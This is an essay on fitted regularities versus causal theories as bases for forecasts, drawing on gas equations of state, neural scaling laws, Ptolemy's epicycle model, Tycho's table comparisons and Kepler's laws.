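# Phenomenological laws and mechanistic theories as bases for forecasting, from Kepler to neural scaling laws

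## Fitted regularities and theories of causes as two bases for a forecast

A scientific forecast can rest on a fitted regularity or on a theory of causes. A phenomenological law is a regularity fitted to measurements, with no account of what produces it. For example, a harbourmaster can fit a formula to years of tide records and use it to predict tomorrow's high tide. A mechanistic theory derives a regularity from interacting parts, forces or processes. A physicist uses such a theory to calculate the tides from the gravity of the Moon and the Sun.

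Fitted regularities and theories of their causes often arrive at different times. Johannes Kepler published his laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619, based on records of the planets' positions, and Isaac Newton derived them from gravitation in 1687. The semiconductor industry had both a trend line for the number of transistors on a chip and a physics of the single transistor. Companies that train neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, use fitted curves to predict how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Nobody yet has an accepted theory of why those curves have the shape they do.

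### Senses of "phenomenological law"

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) distinguishes several meanings that philosophers have given the term "phenomenological law". For Nancy Cartwright, a phenomenological law mentions only observable features of the world, while a theoretical law posits unobservable things behind them. Ernst Mach, on a reading that Siegel and Craver themselves call a caricature, meant relations among our perceptions. Wesley Salmon's examples are bare correlations, such as low tide preceding high tide or a falling barometer preceding a storm, where the first event doesn't cause the second. John Stuart Mill called a law phenomenological when it follows from more fundamental laws. The standard example of Mill's sense is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas through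 a constant R. Physicists can derive it from the motion of molecules.

Whether a law's variables are causes matters much more to a forecaster than whether they are observable. A barometer reading helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it, so it is no longer a useful warning once somebody tampers with the needle. The gas law also covers what happens when somebody acts on the gas. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law relates the heating to the swelling, so it helps to explain the pop. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states in symbols that they do. Siegel and Craver call an explanation of the pop etiological, because it cites what came before the event. They call an explanation of why gases expand constitutive, because it cites the organised parts that make a gas behave as it does. A phenomenological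 law can therefore describe real causes without explaining how they work.

Models differ in how much of a mechanism they show. Craver calls the extreme case a "phenomenal model", a black box that relates inputs to outputs and shows nothing of what lies between. Siegel and Craver count any model that shows some of the internal organisation as a constitutive explanation, however incomplete, and they deny that a good one must include every detail. Whether a model counts as phenomenological or mechanistic also depends on the level of description. Molecules account for the behaviour of a gas, but a theory of gases may simply assume that molecules attract one another, and that attraction has causes too. Siegel and Craver leave open whether all such explanations must reach fundamental physics or can properly stop at a higher level.

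### Three ways to leave the data

Suppose a chemist keeps one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K and measures its pressure at volumes between 10 and 50 litres. Volume times pressure is roughly 24.6 litre-atmospheres each time, so the chemist adopts the law that this product is constant. The law's fitted range is 10 to 50 litres, for that gas at that temperature. Using the law to predict the pressure at 17 litres is interpolation, because the chemist has measurements at both smaller and larger volumes, while using it at 0.1 litres, outside the fitted range, is extrapolation.

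The chemist's rule is a power law, a relation of the form y = a·xᵏ with a fixed exponent k, where a is 24.6 and k is −1. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances represent equal multiples, so it is easy to extend with a ruler. Shrinking the volume by a factor of ten raises the predicted pressure tenfold from any starting point, and the formula does not indicate any volume at which this stops being true.

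Compressing the gas takes the chemist further along the same variable. Using the pressure data to work out the speed of sound in the gas extends the forecast to a quantity that nobody measured. The background conditions can also change while the volume stays well inside the range. At 250 K the product of pressure and volume falls to about 20.5, because the figure of 24.6 depended on the temperature. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and tests of the law under heavy compression don't show whether it can predict the speed of sound.

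Engineers who fit such formulas treat predictions inside and outside the fitted range separately. In *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, Span and Wagner (1996) fitted an elaborate empirical equation to the best available measurements, for temperatures up to 1100 K and pressures up to about 7,900 atm. They estimate its uncertainty in density at 0.03% to 0.05% in the region most important to industry. Outside the fitted range, they still expect reasonable values for basic properties such as pressure, but with an added uncertainty that "cannot be estimated", and they advise against using the equation to calculate the speed of sound or heat capacities. Early versions of the equation also gave unreasonable results at very high temperatures. Span and Wagner corrected this by adding points to the data set that they had obtained by extending a curve on a graph,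 so the equation's good behaviour at those temperatures depends partly on their judgement of what a reasonable curve looks like.

### One mole of carbon dioxide, compressed

The ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 1 atm for the chemist's mole in 24.6 litres, and about 246 atm in 0.1 litres. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published a rival equation in 1873. He recalled its origin in his Nobel lecture: van der Waals (1910), in *The equation of state for gases and liquids*, credits an 1857 treatise by Rudolf Clausius, which derived Boyle's law (pressure varies inversely with volume) from the assumption that a gas consists of fast-moving points. Real molecules take up room and attract one another. Van der Waals put both facts into the equation, which for one mole reads

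p = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The constant b is the volume in which molecules cannot move because of their own size. The constant a measures the attraction between them, which holds the gas together and so lowers the pressure on the walls. For carbon dioxide, the University of Calgary's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* lists a = 3.59 and b = 0.0427, in units of litres, atmospheres and moles. At 0.1 litres, the first term is 24.6 divided by 0.0573, or about 430 atm, and the second is 3.59 divided by 0.01, or 359 atm. Subtracting the second from the first gives a pressure of about 71 atm.

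Span and Wagner's equation reproduces even the most accurate measurements to within their experimental error, so its values can be used in place of a measured pressure. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, it gives densities of 679 kg per cubic metre for the liquid and 269 for the vapour when the two coexist. One mole in 0.1 litres has an average density of 440 kg per cubic metre, which is between these values, so the vessel contains both, with liquid filling about 42% of the space. The pressure is therefore the one at which liquid and vapour coexist, about 66 atm.

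| Volume of one mole at 300 K | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals equation (atm) | Span and Wagner (atm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12.35 litres | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 litres | 246 | 71 | 66 |

In the dilute gas, few instruments could detect an error in either formula. In the dense one, the ideal gas law is too high by a factor of 3.7 and the van der Waals equation by about 7%. Before compressing anything, somebody who knew a and b could have worked out roughly where the ideal gas law would fail. A volume of 24.6 litres is nearly 600 times b, so the molecules' size hardly matters, while 0.1 litres is little more than twice b. The direction of the error depends on the gas. For helium, whose a is about a hundred times smaller than carbon dioxide's, the van der Waals equation gives about 319 atm in 0.1 litres, well above the ideal figure.

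The 7% makes the theory look better than it is, though. The constants a and b are themselves fitted, and chemists usually calculate them from a substance's critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between its liquid and its vapour disappears. Span and Wagner put carbon dioxide's critical point at 304.1 K and 72.8 atm. The Calgary constants imply 303.6 K and 72.9 atm, so a test at 300 K and 66 atm is close to a point that the constants already match.

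The van der Waals equation is less accurate for volume. It puts the critical volume of a mole of carbon dioxide at 3b, or 0.128 litres, whereas Span and Wagner give 0.094 litres. In their table, a mole of the liquid at 220 K occupies 0.038 litres. This is less than b, so the van der Waals equation gives a negative pressure at that volume.

Van der Waals said in his Nobel lecture that he had never expected numerical agreement from an equation with constant a and b, and was astonished that people assumed he had. In a very dilute gas, b is four times the volume of the molecules, and it falls to about half that value under compression, according to a law that nobody had yet found. He called this the weak point in the study of the subject and said he even dreamed about it. His theory identified two causes of the departure from Boyle's law and indicated roughly where they would begin to matter,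 but an engineer who needs an accurate density would still use Span and Wagner's fit.

### The curves of AI training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number (N) of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's error on example data. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and D is the number of tokens in training. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the average error of these predictions, and is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. In the usual formula, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one eighth has a loss of 2.08. Since nobody could predict every word of a text, the average loss has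 a floor, called the irreducible loss. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. The training recipe is everything that researchers hold fixed while they vary N, D and C: the network's architecture, the mixture of data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the optimiser's settings.

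A neural scaling law is a fitted relation between loss and model size, data or compute. Within one family of architectures, the relation is close to a power law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a table beside the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and others. Scientists found many of those laws as regularities and explained them only later. Simon and colleagues expect the same for scaling laws and argue that a comparable theory of training is on its way, but they grant that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

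The comparison fairly describes how the scaling laws came about. It is a weaker reason to trust them at larger scale, because a list of celebrated laws omits the regularities that people fitted and then abandoned. The list also includes Boyle's law, which is very accurate for a dilute gas but predicts a pressure nearly four times too high for the mole in 0.1 litres.

Unlike in the older cases, the small-scale mechanism of training is known. Engineers choose the rule that changes each parameter, and they can record every step. But researchers lack a derivation of the curve from that rule and the structure of the data.

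Developers extend the curve in the same three ways as the chemist. They predict the loss of training runs much larger than any in the fit. They use the loss to infer how well a trained model will do on downstream tasks, which test its abilities. They also change the recipe from one generation of models to the next. Many such forecasts can already be compared with results, which helps establish how much confidence each step deserves. It is less clear whether a theory of training would supply a quantity like van der Waals's b, which can be used to estimate in advance roughly where the straight line will bend.

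## How epicycle models predicted planetary positions

For about fourteen centuries, astronomers forecast planetary positions with a geometrical model that Claudius Ptolemy set out in the *Almagest*, written in Alexandria around AD 150. The model keeps the Earth still and moves each planet on a combination of circles. It contains no forces, and its layout of the heavens is wrong. Yet astronomers still used tables based on it in the 1590s, and the predicted positions were seldom wrong by more than 5 degrees.

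Astronomers mainly forecast a planet's longitude, its angle along the Sun's yearly path against the stars. They gave it in degrees and arcminutes. An arcminute is one sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

### Two circles for an outer planet

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn normally drift eastward against the stars. About every 780 days, Mars slows, stops, moves westward for some weeks, stops again and resumes drifting eastward. This retrograde motion always occurs around opposition, when Mars and the Sun are on opposite sides of the sky.

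Ptolemy reproduced a planet's apparent motion with two circles. The larger circle, the deferent, carries a moving point around the Earth, in about 687 days for Mars. The smaller circle, the epicycle, is centred on that point and carries the planet. Mars's position is the sum of two rotating arrows, a long one from the Earth to the moving point and a short one from that point to Mars.

In Ptolemy's tables, the long arrow turns an average of 0.524 degrees a day, and Mars moves around the epicycle 0.462 degrees a day relative to the long arrow. The short arrow therefore turns against the stars at the sum of these rates, 0.986 degrees a day. This matches the Sun's average rate to the last digit Ptolemy recorded, so the short arrow always points in the direction an evenly moving Sun would lie from the Earth.

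A rough calculation shows how the retrograde motion arises. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, puts Mars's epicycle at two thirds the size of its deferent, so the arrows can be taken as 3 and 2 units long. At opposition the short arrow points back towards the Earth, and Mars is only 1 unit away. The long arrow carries it east at 3 × 0.524 = 1.57, while the short one carries it west at 2 × 0.986 = 1.97. From 1 unit away, the difference of 0.40 appears as a westward motion of 0.4 degrees a day. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, it is 5 units away and both arrows carry it east, so it moves east by about 0.7 degrees a day.

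The two arrows give the right directions because they correspond to real distances in the solar system. To get from the Earth to Mars, one can go from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars. *Determination of Ecliptic Longitude* (Fitzpatrick, 2010) points out that taking the two steps in the opposite order leads to the same place. The step from the Sun to Mars then becomes the deferent, and the step from the Earth to the Sun becomes the epicycle. For Venus and Mercury, the deferent instead represents the Earth's orbit and the epicycle represents the planet's own.

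### The equant

Mars's retrograde loops are unevenly spaced around the sky, and some are wider than others. The point moving around the deferent must therefore appear to travel faster in some parts of its circuit than in others. The simplest way to model this is to place the Earth away from the centre of the deferent, so that a point moving at constant speed looks slower when it is farther away. Hipparchus, whom Ptolemy credits with the method, had used it to explain the Sun's uneven motion.

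For Mars, one such shift cannot match both the spacing and the widths of the loops. Matching the spacing requires a shift of about 0.186 of the deferent's radius. The distance from the Earth to the epicycle would then vary between 0.814 and 1.186 of that radius, and the epicycle would look nearly 50% larger at its nearest than at its farthest, whereas the true difference is about 20%. Fitzpatrick (2010) shows that constant-speed motion on an off-centre circle gets the direction nearly right but doubles the variation in distance.

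Ptolemy halved the shift and also varied the speed. He placed the Earth on one side of the deferent's centre and a second point, the equant, at the same distance on the other side. The moving point stays on the deferent but turns at a constant rate as seen from the equant. At apogee, the part of the deferent farthest from the Earth, the moving point travels more slowly, and the distance makes it look slower still. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 8* (2025), a post on a mathematics blog, calls this a "double slowdown".

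The effect can be calculated. Take the deferent's radius as 1, and let the Earth and the equant each lie a distance e, the eccentricity, from the centre. The mean anomaly M is the angle through which the moving point has turned since perigee, its nearest approach to the Earth, as seen from the equant. It grows steadily with time. The direction seen from the Earth differs from M by a correction q. Since the Earth and the equant are 2e apart, the geometry in Fitzpatrick's *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) gives

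sin q = 2e sin M / r

where r is the distance from the Earth to the moving point. When e is small, r is close to 1 − e cos M, and dividing by that is almost the same as multiplying by 1 + e cos M. The sine of a small angle is also almost equal to the angle itself, in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). The correction is therefore approximately

q = 2e sin M + 2e² sin M cos M = 2e sin M + e² sin 2M

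For a planet that follows Kepler's laws on an ellipse, the same expansion in Fitzpatrick's *Model of Kepler* (2010) gives

q = 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

The first terms are identical, so the two formulas never differ by more than about a quarter of e², in radians. For Mars, with an e of 0.093, the first term reaches 10.7 degrees, and the formulas differ by at most just under 7.5 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The distances agree to within about half a per cent.

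The agreement is close because Ptolemy's equant is in the position of the empty focus of the planet's elliptical orbit. An ellipse has two foci, one on each side of its centre. The Sun is at one of them, and seen from the other, the planet appears to turn at an almost constant rate.

After choosing the arrangement of circles, an astronomer had to fit five numbers for each outer planet: the relative size of the epicycle, the eccentricity, the direction of the apogee, the average speed of the moving point and its position on some starting date. The direction of the short arrow came from the Sun's average motion. The astronomer could then calculate the planet's longitude for any past or future date.

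### How many circles

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers in Castile compiled in the thirteenth century. He found that they used an off-centre deferent, an equant and a single epicycle for each outer planet, with almost all the constants taken from Ptolemy. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful maker of such almanacs in the early 1500s, so Stoeffler had evidently added no circles either. His findings contradict the popular story that astronomers kept Ptolemy's system going by adding epicycles to epicycles until it collapsed, and the 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century.

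Gingerich counts 15 circles for longitudes in Ptolemy's system and 18 in the 1543 system of Nicolaus Copernicus, which put the Sun at the centre.

The number of circles matters for forecasting because a long enough chain of rotating arrows can trace almost any closed path. In such a chain, called a Fourier series, each arrow turns at a whole-number multiple of a basic rate and adds two adjustable numbers, its length and its starting angle. With 50 arrows, somebody could fit decades of Mars observations, including their errors. They could fit a path that no planet has ever followed equally well, so a close fit would be poor evidence about the following decades. With only five numbers to adjust, Ptolemy could fit the planets closely only if their motions had roughly the form of his model.

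### How accurate the tables were

According to Jones (2020), in *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest*, Ptolemy expected a model to fit practically everything observed, including observations not used to build it. He didn't always apply this standard strictly. At one point he cites the phenomena as grounds for preferring one of two models of the Sun's motion, although their longitudes differ by at most 6 arcminutes, too little for his instruments to detect.

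A modern test used the best possible constants, rather than Ptolemy's own, to measure the error due to the form of the model. Ptolemy's arrangement for Mars then stays within 1 degree of a Keplerian orbit, but the best epicycle model for Mercury is wrong by up to 7.5 degrees. Mercury's orbit is strongly off-centre, but the epicycle that represents it is a plain circle with constant speed. Exchanging the epicycle with the circle that carries it would have let Ptolemy give Mercury's orbit an equant and cut the largest error to 1.21 degrees. He denied that this exchange was possible for the inner planets. Regiomontanus proved in the fifteenth century that it was, but no astronomer is known to have proposed such a model for Mercury.

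Using a deferent and epicycle need not make predictions less accurate. Fitzpatrick corrects the model by making both circles follow Kepler's laws, and his formulas match NASA's positions for Mars between 1995 and 2006 to within 14 arcminutes. This is more accurate than any model Ptolemy had.

The best record of how the historical tables performed comes from Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose observations were the most accurate before the telescope. Between 1564 and 1601 he repeatedly compared his observations with predictions from the Alfonsine Tables, based on Ptolemy, and the Prutenic Tables of 1551, which Erasmus Reinhold had calculated from Copernicus's theory. A study in the journal Inference collects these comparisons from Tycho's notebooks. In the selection below, a plus sign means the predicted longitude was too large.

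| Date | Body | Alfonsine (Ptolemy) | Prutenic (Copernicus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1582 | Mars | −5′ | +4′ |
| 9 March 1587 | Sun | +16′ | −32′ |
| 24 April 1589 | Venus | −46′ | +1° 34′ |
| 6 June 1591 | Mars | +4° 21′ | −8′ |
| 6 December 1591 | Saturn | +2° 57′ | −5′ |
| August 1593 | Mars | +5° 19′ | −4° 8′ |
| 25 October 1595 | Mars | −7′ | −1° 59′ |

For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the Copernican longitude was more accurate in 116 of 148 comparisons. The Ptolemaic longitude was more accurate in 54 of 73 comparisons for the Sun and 19 of 30 for Venus. The study concludes that astronomers had good observational reasons to prefer Copernicus, whereas many historians hold that the two systems predicted about equally well.

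The count of wins somewhat overstates the evidence. More than half of the 59 comparisons for Mars date from 1591 and 1593, and many are from successive days, so they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests. The study also reports a median "superiority" for each planet, which is the typical difference between the sizes of the two tables' errors. For Mars it is 1° 16′ in the cases where Copernicus did better. This figure doesn't measure how large either error was. On 29 August 1593, for example, the Copernican table was better by only 10 arcminutes, and both were wrong by more than 4.5 degrees.

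Gingerich emphasised in 1975 that the largest errors for Mars were close to 5 degrees both before and after Copernicus. This is compatible with Copernicus's predictions being more accurate on most dates. His advantage probably came from newer constants, because his geometry was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Fitzpatrick finds that the maximum gap between the modelled orbit and an ellipse is a quarter of e² for both, where e is the eccentricity.

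### The Mars error of August 1593

In August 1593 Tycho measured Mars's longitude as 346° 7½′. The Alfonsine Tables gave 351° 26′ and the Prutenic Tables 342° 0′, so one forecast was too high and the other too low, and both stayed wrong for weeks. Errors of this size recurred every 32 years, when an opposition coincided with Mars's closest approach to the Sun. Kepler noted the next case in 1625.

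Gingerich attributes the error to Copernicus's model of the Earth's orbit. Copernicus had made every planet speed up and slow down except the Earth, which moved at constant speed on an off-centre circle. He had inherited this from Ptolemy's epicycles. With constant speed, the circle has to be off-centre by twice the true amount to account for the Sun's apparent motion. Kepler halved the shift and let the Earth's speed vary. This moved the Earth's calculated position only slightly, but Gingerich and James Voelkel concluded that it removed about 4.5 of the 5 degrees of error, and that the elliptical orbit and its law of speed removed the other half degree.

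Other historians of astronomy have since redone the calculation. They also attribute half a degree of the error to the ellipse and its law of speed, but only another half degree to the Earth's orbit. They argue that the remaining 4 degrees or so came from a wrong value for the direction of Mars's apogee. That value is one of the five fitted numbers, and astronomers could have corrected it without changing any circles.

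The disagreement comes from one step in converting a Sun-centred orbit into a Ptolemaic one. The epicycle follows the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves evenly around the Earth. The real Sun's orbit is displaced from the mean Sun's by a nearly constant amount. This displacement can be transferred to the deferent without changing Mars's position, but the transfer changes the direction in which the deferent is off-centre. For the late sixteenth century, it moves Mars's apogee from a longitude of about 148.3° to 143.3°. A calculation that leaves the apogee at 148.3° reproduces Voelkel and Gingerich's graph, with its peaks of almost 5 degrees, whereas the error stays below 1 degree when the apogee is at 143.3°.

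A 5-degree error in the apogee displaces the moving point on the deferent by only about 1 degree, but the Earth's closeness to Mars at an opposition like that of 1593 magnifies the effect. Mars is then more than three and a half times as far from the Sun as from the Earth, so a displacement that would look like 1 degree from the Sun looks like nearly 4 degrees from the Earth.

Tycho's own figures also support the view that the constants caused the errors. The Ptolemaic and Copernican tables had the same defect in the Earth's orbit or its equivalent, which should have pushed both forecasts in the same direction. Instead, the forecasts erred in opposite directions and were 9.4 degrees apart, so most of that difference must come from constants on which the tables disagreed. Kepler's later success doesn't show whether the constants or the orbits were at fault, because his tables changed both.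 Tycho and his assistant Longomontanus also seem to have found a correct apogee before Kepler joined them.

If this is right, the worst failure in the record is weak evidence against the form of the model. The Alfonsine constants were largely Ptolemy's, so a forecast for 1593 extended a fit to observations more than fourteen centuries old. Refitting the same circles to new observations would have brought the predicted position of Mars to within a degree of the true one. When a fitted law misses badly, a forecaster has to find out whether the formula or its constants are at fault, and the size of the error is a poor guide to which it is.

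### Distances, sizes and phases

Longitudes are directions, and they contain very little information about distance. Doubling the length of both arrows leaves every direction unchanged, so the observations fixed the ratio of Mars's two circles but not their size. Ptolemy took the order of the planets from earlier astronomers, and in that order Mars was always farther away than the Sun (Gingerich 2011). In Copernicus's system, Mars came as close as about half the Sun's distance.

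Tycho tried to settle the question by measuring Mars's distance. He compared its position in the evening with its position before dawn. Between the two observations, the turning of the sky (in Copernicus's view, of the Earth) should have produced a small shift that depends on distance. In 1587 he found a shift that agreed with Copernicus and wrote to several correspondents about it. He later discovered that it came from an error in his correction for refraction, the bending of light by the air. The real shift was too small to measure with the naked eye, because the Sun is about 20 times farther away than astronomers then believed.

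Ptolemy found that the Moon departs further from steady motion around half Moon than at new or full Moon. To reproduce this, he made the centre of the Moon's epicycle move closer to the Earth at half Moon, so that the same epicycle would span a larger angle as seen from Earth. This improved the predicted longitudes, but it also made the Moon's distance vary from about 64 Earth radii down to 33, a figure that Jones cites. A half Moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as a full Moon, and anyone can see without an instrument that it doesn't. The real Moon's distance varies only between about 56 and 64 Earth radii.

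The best-known failure of Ptolemy's epicycle model concerned the phases of Venus. Venus never strays far from the Sun in the sky, so Ptolemy kept the centre of its epicycle in line with the mean Sun. He placed the whole epicycle nearer to the Earth than the Sun is, which meant that Venus would always look less than half lit from the Earth. If he had placed it beyond the Sun, Venus would always have looked more than half lit. In 1610 Galileo began observing Venus through a telescope and saw it change from a nearly full disc to a thin crescent, which neither placement allows.

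The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's distances, but they did not show that the Earth moves, because Tycho's system, in which the Earth stays still and the planets circle the Sun, gives Venus the same phases as Copernicus's. The phases did not affect the predicted longitudes, so an astronomer who only wanted to know where to look for Venus could have kept using the old tables after 1610.

### What was true in the model

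Ptolemy's model is a phenomenological law, because nothing in it explains why the planets move as they do. Even so, much of it corresponds to real features of the solar system. Fitzpatrick's *A Modern Almagest* (2013), a reconstruction of the theory in modern mathematics, interprets the deferents and epicycles as orbits around the Sun. For Mars, the ratio of the epicycle's radius to the deferent's matches the ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to that of Mars. The equant approximates a real change in orbital speed. These parts of the model determine the planets' predicted longitudes, which were accurate.

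The model's false assumptions had little effect on the directions it predicted. The direction from the Earth to the Sun is the same whichever of them stands still, and the order of the planets affects only their distances. Mars's distance and Venus's phases did depend on these assumptions, and the model got both wrong. It got the Moon's distance wrong for a different reason. Ptolemy made that distance vary to improve the predicted angles, and he had no theory of the Moon's motion that might have shown him the error.

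Accurate longitudes could not have shown astronomers in advance which parts of Ptolemy's theory were true. But the epicycle radii of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always point in the same direction, which was a clue because Ptolemy's theory gives no reason why they should. In Copernicus's system all three radii reflect the Earth's own motion, so the planets' orbits cannot be scaled separately. Gingerich regards this as the real simplification in Copernicus's work, since the Copernican system has more circles than Ptolemy's and is not much more accurate.

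Kepler found a second clue when he corrected what was in effect Ptolemy's model by giving the epicycles their own equants, according to Fitzpatrick's *Kepler's Model of the Solar System* (2010). The epicycles of the outer planets, the deferents of the inner planets and the Sun's apparent orbit then all had the same eccentricity, as they should if each represents the Earth's orbit. The corrected model still disagreed with Tycho's observations of Mars by up to 8 arcminutes. Fitzpatrick suggests that Kepler might well have stopped there if the observations had been a little less accurate or Mars's orbit a little less eccentric.

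## Kepler's laws and what Newtonian mechanics added to them

Kepler's first law is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His second is that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun. His third, which relates the planets to one another, is that the square of a planet's period T (the time it takes to go around the Sun once) is proportional to the cube of its mean distance a from the Sun. With T in years and a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's mean distance from the Sun), the third law is T² = a³. Jupiter is at 5.2 AU, so the law gives a period of the square root of 5.2³, or 11.9 years, which matches the observed period.

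Kepler published the ellipse law in *Astronomia nova* in 1609 and the third law in 1619. He also used the area rule in 1609, but stated it clearly only later. All three laws are phenomenological, since none contains a force. Kepler also wanted a causal explanation. He subtitled the 1609 book "Based on Causes, or Celestial Physics" and had a theory of how the Sun drives the planets, but it was wrong. Newton's theory of gravitation let astronomers calculate where Kepler's laws would fail.

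### From eight arcminutes to an ellipse

Kepler's first good model of Mars was still a circle with an equant. He measured from the Sun rather than the Earth, and he let the equant fall anywhere along the line through the Sun and the centre, whereas Ptolemy had put the centre midway between the Earth and the equant. After at least seventy trials, according to Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he had Mars's direction from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes. Mars's latitude, its angle above or below the Sun's yearly path, also depends on its distance, and Kepler found from the latitudes that the model's distances were wrong. Moving the centre back to the midpoint corrected the distances but left errors of up to 8 arcminutes in longitude.

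Kepler could not blame the 8-arcminute misfit on Tycho's observations, which were typically accurate to 2 arcminutes or better. Gingerich points out that an 8-arcminute error seen from the Sun becomes nearly half a degree seen from the Earth when Mars is close. The formulas for the equant and the ellipse imply a misfit of about 8 arcminutes, a quarter of the square of Mars's eccentricity. Kepler gave up the model he called his "vicarious hypothesis" as an account of the orbit, although it forecast longitudes better than the model with more realistic distances. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* recounts that he still used it as a quick way to calculate longitudes until the end of his research.

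Kepler then turned to physics and supposed that the Sun rotates and pushes the planets around with a magnetic emanation that weakens in proportion to distance. A planet's speed should therefore be inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, which is exactly true only at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit. To calculate travel times from this rule, he had to add up many distances. He replaced the sum with the area that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out, although he knew the substitution was not strictly valid. The area rule worked well for the Earth, but it brought back the error of 8 arcminutes when he applied it to Mars on a circular orbit.

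By triangulating Mars at several points, Kepler found that its path curved inside the circle. He first tried an egg-shaped oval. *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) calculates that, a quarter of the way round, this oval lay inside the circle by about e² of the radius, where e is the eccentricity, or 0.86% for Mars. From more accurate distances, Kepler found that the true path ran halfway between the oval and the circle, about 0.43% of the radius inside the circle.

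An elliptical orbit fits Tycho's observations, but so do other curves. Kepler tried one that he called "puffy-cheeked" and rejected it only because he made a mistake in the calculation. He settled on the ellipse once he saw that the Sun lay at one focus and that the magnetic force he had proposed could produce such an orbit. In his theory, the planet is a magnet whose axis keeps a fixed direction, so the Sun attracts it during one half of the orbit and repels it during the other.

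David Fabricius, an astronomer who had corresponded with Kepler for years, wrote to him that a set of circles could match the observations equally well. Kepler replied that this theory was a beautiful daughter of geometry who would seduce the husbands of his own daughters, "born of mother physics". Kepler left the theory out of his book and ended the correspondence.

Kepler had no concept of inertia, so he thought a planet would stop unless a force from the Sun kept pushing it along. No such force exists, but he was right that the cause of the motion is in the Sun, and an orbit whose geometry centres on the Sun suited that idea better than Fabricius's circles did. The data for Mars alone could not have decided between the two. Kepler's false theory guided him to the right curve partly because it put the cause in the right place.

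The choice mattered for extrapolation because curves that nearly coincide for Mars can differ noticeably for a more eccentric orbit. Kepler barely checked the other planets before giving them all ellipses. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) quotes his reason: "the harmony of nature demanded that all have similar habits". Most of their orbits were too close to circular to test the idea. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, notes that the short axis of Mars's orbit is less than half a per cent shorter than the long one, and that the differences for Venus, the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn are smaller still. The difference for Mercury is 2%.

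### The transit of Mercury in 1631

Kepler published his *Rudolphine Tables* in 1627, and in 1629 he announced that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died in 1630. In Paris, the priest and philosopher Pierre Gassendi projected an image of the Sun about 20 cm wide onto a screen in a dark room. He began watching two days early because he distrusted the prediction, but it rained. On the 7th the sky cleared, and he saw Mercury as a black dot so small that he at first took it for a sunspot.

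Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, a series of lectures on Newton, gives the errors in longitude of three sets of tables. Kepler's tables were wrong by 13 arcminutes, those of the Dutch astronomer Philip Lansbergen by more than 1 degree, and those of Longomontanus, Tycho's former assistant, by more than 4 degrees. Mercury moved across the Sun at about 6 arcminutes an hour, so an error of 4 degrees would have sent an observer to the telescope more than a day and a half too early or too late.

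Accounts of Kepler's error differ. The *Dictionary* puts it at 10 arcminutes. Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* reports that Mercury came nearly five hours earlier than Kepler had predicted, which would amount to about 29 arcminutes at its speed across the Sun. Lansbergen's error was twice as large as even the higher figure.

After 1631, nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse, but almost none adopted the area rule. They usually substituted an equant at the empty focus. The transit was weaker evidence for the ellipse in particular than its wide adoption suggests. For Mercury, the quarter-of-e² gap between a circle with a well-placed equant and Kepler's laws is 36 arcminutes as seen from the Sun. From the Earth, it would be at most about 17 arcminutes in a November transit, because Mercury is then more than twice as far from the Earth as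 from the Sun. The rival theories were off by 1 to 4 degrees, so most of their error must have come from other parts of those theories. Smith still defends the astronomers, arguing that it is reasonable for scientists to adopt a position on strong early evidence and look for better evidence afterwards.

Further evidence came in 1639, when the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks observed a transit of Venus. Kepler had stated that Venus would not cross the Sun again between 1631 and 1761, but his own tables implied the 1639 transit, as Gingerich (2005) notes in *Credentialing Kepler*.

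### The third law and the mass of the Sun

Kepler had looked for a relation between distance and period since the 1590s. A formula he published in 1596 put the ratio of Mercury's distance to Venus's about 13% above Copernicus's value. When he found the correct law in 1618, he explained it with his solar force. In his theory, a more distant planet has a longer path and receives a weaker push, so its period should be proportional to a². The observed period is proportional to a^(3/2), so he assumed that the planets' densities fall with distance as 1/√a. The planets' apparent sizes in a telescope gave this assumption a little support. Otherwise, he chose the densities to fit a law he already had, so the derivation gave him no new reason to believe it.

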